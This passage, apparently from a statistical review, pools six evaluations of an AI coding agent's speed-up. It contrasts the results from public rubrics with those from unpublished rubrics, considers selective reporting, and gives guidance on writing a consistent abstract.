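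The agent probably speeds up programming, but these six evaluations are not enough to establish by how much. Those with public rubrics give a typical speed-up of 1.16 (95% interval 1.04 to 1.30), and those with unpublished rubrics give 2.11 (1.62 to 2.73). The combined estimate is 1.48 (0.96 to 2.28) if developers reported every result, and 1.36 (1.02 to 1.81) if each result with an unpublished rubric was the best of five equally good variants. The actual number of variants is unknown. Differences in rubrics, tasks or selection could each explain the gap between the two groups, and six results are too few to test whether others are missing. Releasing the outputs and scores of all variants tested in the evaluations with unpublished rubrics would reduce the uncertainty most.

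Many readers will see only the abstract. In *Reporting the review*, Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues (2026) ask authors to keep results, caveats and conclusions consistent between the main text and any summary. An abstract that says only "the agent makes programmers 48% faster" would fail that standard. A single sentence can meet it: "Speed-ups averaged 1.16 in evaluations with public rubrics and 2.11 in those with unpublished rubrics, but we cannot identify the reasons for the difference from these data."
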